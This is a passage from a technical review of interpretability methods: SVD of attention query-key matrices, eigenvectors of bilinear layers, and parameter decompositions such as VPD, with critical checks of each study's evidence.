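where N is the number of features, D is the number of dimensions and E is zero for isotropic features. They measure E by its largest singular value, which was between 10 and 55 depending on the layer. At 10, the features have 11 times as much squared length along one direction as along an average direction.

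A further theorem guarantees approximate alignment if E is small. If E has size e for both query and key features, the sine of the angle between feature and singular vector is less than τ/(1 − τ), where τ = 4e² + 4e. For e = 0.05, the cosine of this angle is above 0.96. The bound becomes uninformative once e exceeds about 0.11, so it does not constrain the alignment of features like those measured in GPT-2.

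The researchers therefore tested larger values of E in a simulation. They fixed 20 features in 10 dimensions. Eight of these made up the four pairs that the head should find, and were orthogonal to each other and to the rest. They then stretched all the features along one random direction, which gave values of E up to 50, and trained only the head. The average cosine between a chosen feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75 even near the top of this range, and multiplying the singular vectors by C_X improved the match considerably.

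Franco and colleagues call this alignment good, but 0.75 is close to the cosine in the opening example when the SVD mixes two features completely. The measure also takes the best match among ten singular vectors, and even a random direction in ten dimensions has an average best match of about 0.61 among ten orthogonal vectors. Features in a real model may also crowd into many directions at once, which this simulation does not cover.

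### More pairs than dimensions

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, but it might need to recognise more than 64 pairs of features. Franco and colleagues simulated this with a head of five dimensions and up to ten pairs. The pairs with the highest targets each had their own singular direction, and those with the lowest targets mostly shared the weakest one. The same happened with ten dimensions and up to 20 pairs.

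If two rules share a singular direction, the head also attends in cases neither rule covers, when the query feature from one occurs with the key feature from the other. A researcher who examined that direction would find several unrelated features on each side. Researchers try to separate these features using decompositions with more parts than the matrix's rank.

### Do the targets favour alignment?

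These simulations with several pairs all use distinct targets, such as 24, 21, 18 and 15. Franco and colleagues chose those values to produce clearly different amounts of attention after the softmax. But distinct strengths are also one of the two conditions for the SVD to separate features.

If two pairs had equal targets, and their features were orthogonal and equally long, their singular values would be equal. The SVD could then return mixtures of the two rules even if the head stored both perfectly. In practice, random variation in training would make one rule slightly stronger, but a small overlap between their features could still mix them. A simulation with equal targets would show how often this mixing happens.

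The run with 20 pairs is a harder test, because neighbouring targets can differ by only 4%. With strengths of 26 and 25, an overlap of 0.004 on both sides would tilt a singular vector by about 6 degrees. The alignment in that run therefore shows that the features became very nearly orthogonal, at least where the targets were close. The run does not test equally important features, such as those in a head that matches each month of the year with itself.

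*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* includes a toy task closer to this case. Each key token contains a label and two hidden variables, and each variable is a list of several independent, equally important numbers. The query token contains the same two variables as one of the keys, encoded differently, and a single head has to find that key and output its label.

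The paper's method recovers each variable's subspace without the SVD of Ω. It averages the products qkᵀ of query and key vectors over token pairs where the variable matches, then subtracts the average over pairs where it does not, keeping the other variable the same. An SVD of the difference gives the subspace. The method found the correct number of dimensions as long as the two variables together had fewer dimensions than the head. Swapping two keys' components in both subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other.

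The paper also reports that the head splits each variable into its separate numbers, because each number in the query interacts mainly with the same number in the key. This is weaker evidence of a split than it seems. If all these interactions are equally strong, the table of interactions is a multiple of the identity matrix, which stays the same under any rotation, so it doesn't single out individual directions within the well-defined subspace.

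When the variables had more dimensions than the head, many of their components interacted. In Franco and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, most of the interference fell on the weakest pairs. The two tasks differ in several ways, but unequal targets are a likely reason for the simulation's more orderly result.

### Sparse attention in Pythia and GPT-2

No one knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues test a prediction instead. If a token pair contains only a few features that a head detects, and each aligns with one singular vector, only a few of the terms σₖ(uₖ·r)(vₖ·s) should be large. They call this sparse attention decomposition. They apply it to relative attention, a key token's score minus the average score of the other key tokens.

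One of their measures of sparsity is

S = (average of |tₖ|)² / (average of tₖ²)

where tₖ is the contribution of singular direction k. It equals 1 if all 64 contributions have the same size and 1/64 ≈ 0.016 if only one is non-zero. In the toy model, S fell during training for token pairs that contained one or two of the chosen feature pairs. It stayed much higher for token pairs that contained none.

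The researchers then tracked S in Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model saved at many stages of training. They used one indirect-object prompt, about Simon giving something to Andrew, and 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task. The average S fell during training, much as it did in the toy model. Some heads remained less sparse than others, perhaps because they use more features.

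Their other measure is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the full relative attention. For the Pythia heads, this number was typically between one and four by the end of training. On 128 prompts, it was also small for most of the GPT-2 small heads they examined.

A low count is weak evidence on its own because positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, the terms 5, 4, 3, −3, −3 and −4 add up to 2, so the count is one even though all six are similar in size. For 64 independent, normally distributed random numbers with a positive total, the count is usually about three. S does not have this problem because it uses the sizes of all the terms. The signal-selection rule that Franco and Crovella used for circuit tracing in 2024 amounts to the same count applied to the ordinary score, so the same caution applies to the small numbers in that study.

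### The random-rotation control

A few large singular values could make the terms sparse even without alignment. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors of each Pythia head but kept the singular values. With the rotated vectors, S no longer fell during training.

In Pythia, the largest contributions often came from some of the smallest singular values. With a low-rank matrix, they would come from the largest ones. This also shows that the sparsity depends on how the token vectors line up with particular singular directions.

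But the rotated matrix no longer computes the head's attention scores. The control shows that the trained directions matter, but it does not compare the SVD with other ways to split the original matrix. For any 64 × 64 rotation R, the columns of UΣ^½R and VΣ^½R also give 64 rank-one components that add up to Ω. If most of these splits gave much less sparse terms on the same tokens, that would be better evidence that the SVD finds special directions.

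The large contributions from small singular values are also surprising given the toy model, in which the most important pairs have the largest singular values. The two results are compatible, because a direction with a small singular value can still produce a large term if the tokens have large components along it. In the simulations with too many pairs, however, several features shared the weakest singular direction. If real heads behave the same way, some of the directions that contribute most in Pythia may be among the least likely to match a single feature.

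### Sparsity without alignment

Mixed singular vectors can also produce sparse scores. In the opening example with equal strengths, suppose the query token is a₁ and the key token is b₁. One singular direction contributes 0.605 to the score and the other contributes 0.405, for a total of 1.01. If the other 62 terms are zero, S is 0.03, compared with 0.016 under perfect alignment. Both scores are very sparse, but in the mixed case neither singular vector is a feature.

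In 2024, Franco and Crovella argued that when features are only nearly orthogonal, singular vectors are more likely to "sparsely encode" them than to match them one to one. This encoding could let an attention head recognise more subspaces than it has dimensions.

One of their results fits this account. They measured how much of each token's vector lay in the subspace spanned by the 12 singular directions that attention head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, used most often. This amount clearly separated names from other words. The subspace therefore carries information about names, but the result gives no reason to label any individual direction.

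Sparse scores could also come from a component that all tokens share. Suppose every query token has a large component along the same direction, and one of the head's left singular vectors lies close to it. That singular direction could dominate the score for every query without distinguishing between queries. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors in real models may align with such common directions, but add that many seem interpretable, which suggests that shared components do not explain all of them.

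In the toy model, sparsity depended on whether the features the head detects were present. In GPT-2 small, however, Franco and Crovella found that heads use a small, consistent set of singular directions even when they are not attending strongly to a token, and that this set is entirely different from the one they use when they are. Real heads may have features that suppress attention, which the toy model's targets did not include.

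### Features that need several directions

Franco and colleagues allow a feature to occupy either one dimension or a subspace spanned by a few singular vectors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* again compares matched and unmatched token pairs, and finds that features in Llama 3.1 8B vary widely in their number of dimensions. It counts a feature's dimensions as the number of largest singular values whose squares add up to 99% of the sum of all squared singular values.

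| Feature | What the head matches | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Category | items in a list with a requested category, such as fruit | 1 per category |
| Order | a box with an object by their position in the list | usually 2–3 |
| Word identity | a box with an object by which object it is | usually 9–10 |

The order and identity features come from prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes and then ask where one of them is. Swapping the components of two boxes in either subspace moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping them in both subspaces moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. For categories, swapping components in a five-dimensional subspace also moved attention, but not all of it, so the head must also use other information.

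If word identity occupies nine or ten dimensions, a singular vector inside that subspace could represent an arbitrary mixture of words, as in the case of equal strengths. The method is limited in its own way because a researcher has to choose in advance which feature to look for, but this also makes it an independent test of alignment. Researchers could check whether the subspaces it finds coincide with those spanned by a few singular vectors of Ω in the same heads.

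## Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

An MLP layer computes W₂φ(W₁x), where φ is a nonlinear function. Without φ, the product W₂W₁ would describe the whole layer. Because φ is nonlinear, no single matrix describes the layer the way one describes a head's attention scores, and the effects of W₁'s singular directions do not simply add up.

Most current language models use a gated version of this layer. It has two input matrices, W and V, and computes

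P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, σ is a nonlinear function and P maps the result back to the residual stream. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as models that use SwiGLU, the variant in which σ is the Swish function. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without σ. It is still nonlinear, because it multiplies two functions of the input, but linear algebra can describe it exactly.

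### A layer made of quadratic forms

Neuron h of a bilinear layer reads two directions, w_h and v_h, multiplies the results and writes the direction p_h. To find the layer's output along some direction u, we add up the neurons:

u·y = Σ_h (u·p_h)(w_h·x)(v_h·x) = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ_h (u·p_h) w_h v_hᵀ

The output along u is therefore a quadratic form, a bilinear form with the same vector on both sides. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call Q an interaction matrix. Its entry Qᵢⱼ is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. Stacking the interaction matrices for all output coordinates gives a third-order tensor with one output index and two input indices.

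Only the symmetric part of Q matters, because both vectors are x, as when a token attends to itself. We can therefore replace Q by ½(Q + Qᵀ). A symmetric matrix has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, which are directions that it only rescales, by factors called eigenvalues. With unit eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ,

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term depends on only one direction. The absolute values of the eigenvalues are the singular values of Q, so keeping the terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best low-rank approximation, as with the SVD.

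Squaring removes the sign of eᵢ·x, so a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x. With biases, the product (w·x + b)(v·x + c) also contains a constant and a linear term, and the linear term can make the two outputs differ. Appending a 1 to x lets a single, larger Q represent all three terms.

### Eigenvectors or factors?

The smallest interesting case is a layer with one neuron and the output x₁x₂. Its symmetric interaction matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½, which gives

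x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For x = (3, 2), this is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Every neuron whose two reading directions, w and v, are not parallel likewise has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. If w and v have length one, these eigenvalues are ½(w·v + 1) and ½(w·v − 1), and their eigenvectors lie along w + v and w − v, respectively.

Both descriptions are exact, but they suggest different parts. If x₁ and x₂ each stand for a separate property of the input, the factors match those properties and the eigenvectors mix them. The eigenvectors also depend on the units. If we measure x₁ on a scale that doubles its values, the eigenvectors in the new coordinates correspond to 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ in the old ones. In general,

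x₁x₂ = ¼(ax₁ + x₂/a)² − ¼(ax₁ − x₂/a)²

for any non-zero a, and only the requirement that the two directions be orthogonal selects a = 1. The factors don't have this problem. Apart from their order and scale, x₁ and x₂ are the only two linear functions whose product is x₁x₂.

In other cases, the eigenvectors and the factors agree. For example, if a layer compares an image x with a template t by computing (t·x)², then t is the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue, and both factors are also t.

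### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on small networks with one bilinear layer, trained to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For each class, they took u to be the direction that the network's last matrix uses to compute that class's score. They then computed the eigenvectors of Q and used the network's embedding matrix to display them as images.

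Only a small share of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal top stroke at two positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Those with negative eigenvalues mostly detected shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST the eigenvectors responded to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

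An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), measured how many eigenvectors a digit classifier needs. In a model with 300 dimensions, keeping only the 10 largest eigenvalues for each digit, positive and negative together, reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar across training runs. In the later paper, the top eigenvectors of models of the same size had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The comparison was made in pixel space, which all the models share, so differently rotated internal coordinates could not hide a match.

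Some of these readable images depended on how the networks were trained. Without regularisation (measures that make a network less likely to fit accidents of its training data), the eigenvectors gave large weight to isolated pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these artefacts. In the earlier paper, noise between layers raised accuracy on held-out images from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well made the eigenvectors cleaner but returned accuracy to its original level, so two networks can be equally accurate even if only one has eigenvectors that are easy to read.

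The effect of noise on rank is less clear. The later paper associates more noise with a lower rank in its main text, but in an appendix, noise raises the effective rank and weight decay lowers it. The appendix measures effective rank as (Σ|λᵢ|)² / Σλᵢ², the participation ratio of the eigenvalues' magnitudes. The appendix result is more convincing because it is a measurement, and it implies that the easier-to-read eigenvectors came with a higher rank.

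Readable images, like readable word lists, are weak evidence on their own, so a task with a known answer is a better test. Pearce and colleagues used one from a public interpretability challenge, where the task is to classify images by whether they resemble either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. They trained a bilinear network with biases on this task. One eigenvalue was large and the rest were close to zero. The large eigenvalue's eigenvector closely resembled the hidden picture, so the method recovered the rule from the weights alone. However, the rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well, because a squared dot product with a pattern is large for both the pattern and its negative.

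### Adversarial images from the weights

If the eigenvectors describe what the network uses, it should be possible to use them to fool it. Pearce and colleagues used them to build masks to add to digit images, without running the network or training anything. An eigenvector for the digit 3 would not make a good mask by itself, because it overlaps with the eigenvectors of other digits. They therefore took ten eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues and, for each one, used the pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse) to find a pattern whose dot product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the other nine.

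The resulting mask for 3 did not look like a 3. It lowered accuracy much more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and many of the misclassified images were labelled 3. In a network trained without noise, a mask confined to border pixels active in fewer than 1% of images also worked, so the odd pixels in the eigenvectors were a real weakness of the network. Shuffling is a lenient control because it destroys all spatial structure. A faint image of an average 3 would have been a stricter control.

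### How "not" reverses sentiment

Pearce and colleagues also trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The middle layers of a deep model have no class scores to serve as output directions, so the team used features from sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP layers' inputs and outputs.

One output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. The largest entries in its interaction matrix pair negation features with features that predict negative words such as "bad". Features of the same kind interact little with each other. The layer therefore multiplies the two kinds together, so if the input features predict "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer makes "good" more likely.

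The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which is close to the pattern for x₁x₂. A sentiment feature alone has about equal components along both eigenvectors, so its two squared terms nearly cancel. Let p and n be the input's dot products with the two eigenvectors. Then

0.62p² − 0.66n² ≈ (0.79p + 0.81n)(0.79p − 0.81n)

These factors are almost orthogonal. Since neither concept interacts with itself, each should lie close to one of the factors within the plane of the two eigenvectors. In this circuit, the factors are better candidates for functional parts than the eigenvectors, which mix negation and sentiment.

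When the feature was active, the two eigenvectors predicted its strength with a correlation of 0.66, rising to 0.76 for large values. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. Removing the two directions and checking whether the model still reversed sentiment would be a stronger test than a correlation.

They then measured the same correlation for many output features in three models, the largest of which has 335 million parameters. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector and exceeded 0.75 for most features with two. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for 56% of the variance, so these approximations capture much, but far from all, of what determines a feature's strength. The measurements include only tokens on which the feature is active. Correlations were generally lower on other tokens, so a few eigenvectors may not predict when a feature is inactive.

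The result also depends on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders for different lengths of time on one layer of the largest model. Sixteen times as much training raised the average two-eigenvector correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, but lowered the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. Since the bilinear layer was the same each time, a low correlation could mean that the autoencoder chose poor output directions rather than that the layer's computation has high rank.

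### When the parts are unique

One limit of the method is that it requires choosing an output direction. To find output directions from the weights instead, Pearce and colleagues flatten the tensor into a matrix, with one row per output coordinate and one column per pair of inputs, and take its SVD. For a digit classifier, the strongest output direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. Less important directions were harder to describe.

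Orthogonality is the other limit. The eigenvectors for one output direction must be orthogonal, so they can split or mix overlapping features just as singular vectors do. Equal eigenvalues again leave the choice of eigenvectors partly arbitrary, as in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, whose eigenvalues are ½, ½, −½ and −½. Factors don't settle the matter here either, because

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + x₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − x₂)

and a two-neuron layer could compute either side.

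A second output can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the layer must also produce x₁x₂ − x₃x₄, using only two neurons. For each neuron, some combination of the two outputs cancels the other neuron, so that combination must be a single product. Up to scale, the only combinations that are single products are the sum, 2x₁x₂, and the difference, 2x₃x₄, so the neurons must compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, up to scale.

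This is an advantage of tensors over matrices. We can always mix the components of a matrix with an invertible R and get the same sum, but mixing the components of a tensor usually creates cross terms that do not cancel. Joseph Kruskal proved a general version in 1977. Consider a tensor that is a sum of r rank-one tensors, each with an output vector p_h and two input vectors w_h and v_h. For each of the three sets of vectors, let k be the largest number such that every choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent. If

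k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2r + 2

then no other sum of r rank-one tensors gives the same tensor, apart from reordering the terms and moving scale factors among the vectors in a term.

The theorem is hard to apply to language models. The TinyStories transformer has 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons per MLP layer. Each k is at most 512, so the left side of the condition is at most 1,536, but it must be at least 4,098. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the decomposition could still be unique.

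The layer's function also determines only the symmetric part of the tensor. Symmetrising turns each neuron into two terms with the same output vector, so k_P drops to 1. With 2r terms, the left side of Kruskal's condition is at most 4r + 1 and the right side is 4r + 2, so the condition never holds. Other arguments can still prove that the neurons are unique, as in the two-output example.

Even a unique decomposition might not reveal any features. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that a bilinear layer's weights already form a sum of r rank-one tensors, one for each neuron. If that sum is unique, an algorithm that decomposes the weights into r such terms can only return the neurons, and each neuron could still respond to several unrelated things.

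### Several layers at once

In a deeper network, one could treat each eigenvector as an output direction for the layer below and repeat the process. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this for a two-layer digit classifier, but the number of eigenvectors multiplies with every layer. With 300 dimensions, two layers give up to 90,000 eigenvectors for each digit.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid this growth. They treat a stack of bilinear layers as one large tensor, which they never write out in full, and look for the important directions at each connection between layers:

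1. Starting at the input, they rewrite each layer so that it writes in orthonormal coordinates, and move whatever is left over into the next layer.
2. Starting at the output, they calculate how strongly the rest of the network responds to each direction at each connection.
3. They drop the directions with the weakest response.

They applied this to a three-layer network that reads house numbers in street photographs (the SVHN dataset). They could drop about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The table compares the effective number of dimensions at each connection with the result of an ordinary SVD of each layer.

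| Connection | SVD of each layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The SVD of one layer doesn't account for the rest of the network, so a weight matrix can look far from low-rank even when the network as a whole uses only a few of its directions. However, part of the low rank here has a simple cause, which is that the first two layers were almost linear. Products with the constant input made up about 90% of those layers' weights, measured by the sum of squares or something similar.

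Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare whole networks instead of looking for parts. They symmetrise each layer's tensor and compute a cosine similarity between two networks from their weights. A layer that computes x₁x₂ and one that computes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² have different neurons but a similarity of 1.

To test the measure, they trained an SVHN classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. They calculated how much more similar training checkpoints were when both came from the same side of this change than when they came from opposite sides. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a difference of 0.09. The weight-based measure gave 0.24 for the whole tensor and 0.43 for the part that computes the score for the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires knowing the trigger. The weight-based measure assumes Gaussian inputs,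 so it can also detect changes that don't affect the outputs on any real image.

### Gated layers in current models

None of these exact methods applies directly to SwiGLU. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that a layer with a nonlinear activation has no tensor of this kind. One can stack a SwiGLU layer's three weight matrices into a single array, but the layer does not use that array as a tensor in its computation.

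The difference is large when the gate is negative. If w·x = −1 and the gate value v·x = −4, a bilinear neuron produces 4, but a SwiGLU neuron produces only 0.07, because Swish(−4) is −0.07. Swapping the two values leaves the bilinear result at 4 but changes the SwiGLU result to 1.08. The two input vectors therefore have different roles in a SwiGLU neuron, and symmetrising would erase that difference. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) keeps the roles separate and sorts neurons into six classes by the angles between their gate, input and output vectors. A "depletion" neuron, for example, removes the gate direction from the residual stream.

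Another approach is to approximate a trained layer with a quadratic function. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best approximation when the inputs are Gaussian, for both ordinary and gated layers. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which set negative numbers to zero, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs.

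That figure is weaker evidence about the trained network than it might seem, because a quadratic closely fits even a single untrained ReLU neuron. If the neuron's input z has a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic is about 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z², which explains 97% of the variance. The quadratic also fails far from typical inputs. At z = −5, it gives about 2.7, while the neuron gives 0.

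Their intervention is better evidence. They fitted a linear approximation to the same classifier and removed its four strongest singular directions from the images, which reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten directions reduced accuracy to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, look for a gate that keeps the eigenvectors interpretable. Their function shrinks large gate values, so that 10 becomes about 1.7. On Fashion-MNIST it reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a bilinear layer and 86.8% for SwiGLU. The strongest eigenvectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. But xᵀQx no longer equals the layer's output, so the eigenvectors, though exact for the weights, only approximately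 describe the function the layer computes.

Using bilinear layers from the start would avoid the approximation, and the reduction in performance appears small. In six-layer TinyStories models, Pearce and colleagues found a loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear result. After equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs (2026) trained models with 500 million parameters and also replaced the softmax in attention. These models needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, though Riggs, allowing for flaws in the comparison, estimates a range from 15% worse to 10% better. It is unknown whether the gap stays this small in models hundreds of times larger.

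Further training can also make an existing model bilinear. Swish multiplies z by sigmoid(βz), so at β = 0 it is the linear function z/2. Pearce and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 120 million tokens while lowering β from 1 to 0, and then on 280 million more. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained equally long with its original gates, which corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity. The eigenvectors of the converted model describe its new weights exactly, but the original model may have computed the same predictions differently.

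## Decompositions into more rank-one parts than the rank

SVDs and eigendecompositions cannot return more components than the rank of a matrix, but a network that uses superposition can store more mechanisms in a matrix than that. Suppose a network squeezes three inputs into two dimensions and then recovers them. Its first matrix, W, has the columns

b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), b₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

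which are unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. The second matrix is Wᵀ, followed by a ReLU. If only the first input is present, with strength 1, W outputs b₁. Wᵀ takes the dot products of b₁ with the three columns, which are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, the correct answer.

The network has three mechanisms, one for each input, but the SVD of W does not show them. The product WWᵀ is b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ + b₃b₃ᵀ, which equals 1.5 times the identity matrix. Both singular values of W are therefore √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so any orthonormal basis of the output space can serve as its left singular vectors.

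W is also the sum of three rank-one components, each of which reads one input and writes one of the three vectors. The reason to prefer this split comes from the inputs rather than the algebra. When only the first input is present, the other two components output zero, so we can remove them without changing the result. With an SVD, the network would usually need both singular directions for every input. In the second matrix, the components that read b₂ and b₃ each output −0.5 when given b₁, but we can still remove them because the ReLU would set those outputs to zero anyway. Parameter decomposition methods use this kind of evidence to look for components that add up to the weights, only a few of which the network needs for any one input.

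### From whole-network vectors to rank-one components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) treats all the weights of a network as one long vector. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits this vector into a sum of components of the same length, so a single component can cover several layers. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the components estimated to contribute most and trains them to reproduce the original output.

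A further penalty keeps the components simple by summing σᵖ, with p below 1, over the singular values σ of the active components' matrices. At p = 1 this sum would be the nuclear norm, and smaller values of p favour low rank more strongly.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. One network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and another spreads each function over several layers. But each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. For the small language model discussed below, storing 10,000 components would require about 280 billion numbers.

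Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses rank-one components of single matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, each component takes only 1,536 numbers to specify. The method also trains an auxiliary network to predict which components are needed for a given input, and checks the predictions by randomly weakening the others.

Local loss landscape decomposition (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) reconstructs gradients rather than weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes the method as taking the gradient of a measure of output differences for each example and looking for a few directions in weight space that reconstruct it. These directions can have a rank above one and need not add up to the network's weights.

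### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues extended the stochastic method to a complete language model and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It trains the components and the auxiliary network together, while the language model stays fixed:

1. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of rank-one components uvᵀ plus a remainder Δ, which contains whatever the components miss. The components need not be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the rank. A penalty keeps Δ small.
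2. The auxiliary network takes the language model's activations and outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for every component at every token. This is the component's causal importance. If g is 0, removing the component at that token should not change the predictions. If g is 1, the component has to stay. Δ always has an importance of 0.
3. The method multiplies each component by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 keeps its full strength whatever r is, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
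4. The language model runs with the masked matrices, and training reduces the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions. In some runs r is random. In others, an adversary adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible.
5. Two penalties push the importance values down, so that each token needs few components.

Masking components independently is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded ones at once. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5. VPD should therefore mark both as important.

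The first penalty adds up gᵖ over all components and tokens, and p is lowered from 2 to 0.4 during training. This penalty doesn't discourage one component from doing two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed components that did one job when the input had a large positive dot product with v and another when the dot product was large and negative. They therefore added a penalty of s log₂(1 + s), where s is a component's total over a batch. A component that does two jobs, on 500 tokens each, has a penalty of about 9,970. Splitting the jobs between two components lowers the combined penalty to about 8,970.

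An adversary can also be too strict. Suppose a model has 100 unneeded components, of which 50 each add 0.1 to a logit and 50 each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes every negative contribution and keeps every positive one can shift it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that it has to find flaws that affect many texts.

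### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They started with 38,912 components, of which 9,972 remained "live", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. An average token needed 205 components.

VPD can use more components than a matrix's rank, but here it mostly used fewer. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432, nearly twice the number of live components. The query matrices of the second layer's six heads, which the researchers decompose as a single matrix, have only 15 live components. The other components and Δ make up the rest of that matrix, but the auxiliary network almost never marks them as needed.

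The auxiliary network is a transformer with about 540 million weights, judging by its published dimensions. That is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and nobody has decomposed the auxiliary network itself.

The table shows how well the language model predicts held-out text with different masks, always without Δ. "Compute recovered" is the fraction of the original model's training that it took to reach the same loss.

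| Components used | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping every component marked as at all important and removing the rest raises perplexity by about 26%. Random masks differ only in restoring some of the removed components at random strengths, yet they give lower perplexity, so together those components must still contribute something useful. Bushnaq and colleagues could have trained directly for a low loss with only the important components, but they warn that a decomposition can then score well without capturing what the original model does.

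The adversarial test reveals a larger weakness. The average KL divergence was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded components make the predictions far worse than uninformed guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should survive every attack, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

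### Feature splitting and agreement between runs

Feature splitting is a common problem with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. As their dictionaries grow, a broad feature often breaks into several narrower ones, so the number of features depends on the dictionary's size. In an extreme case, a method could store a separate component for every training example and reproduce the model's outputs without describing how the model works.

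VPD's random masks discourage splitting one mechanism into near-copies. If a decomposition used ten near-copies and marked only one as needed, the masks would also partly switch on the other nine. The output would then be too large and would usually point in the wrong direction.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of components. The number of live components stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which is below 9,972 because this count includes only components active at least once per million tokens. Accuracy and the number of active components per token also stayed about the same. By contrast, two kinds of transcoder used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

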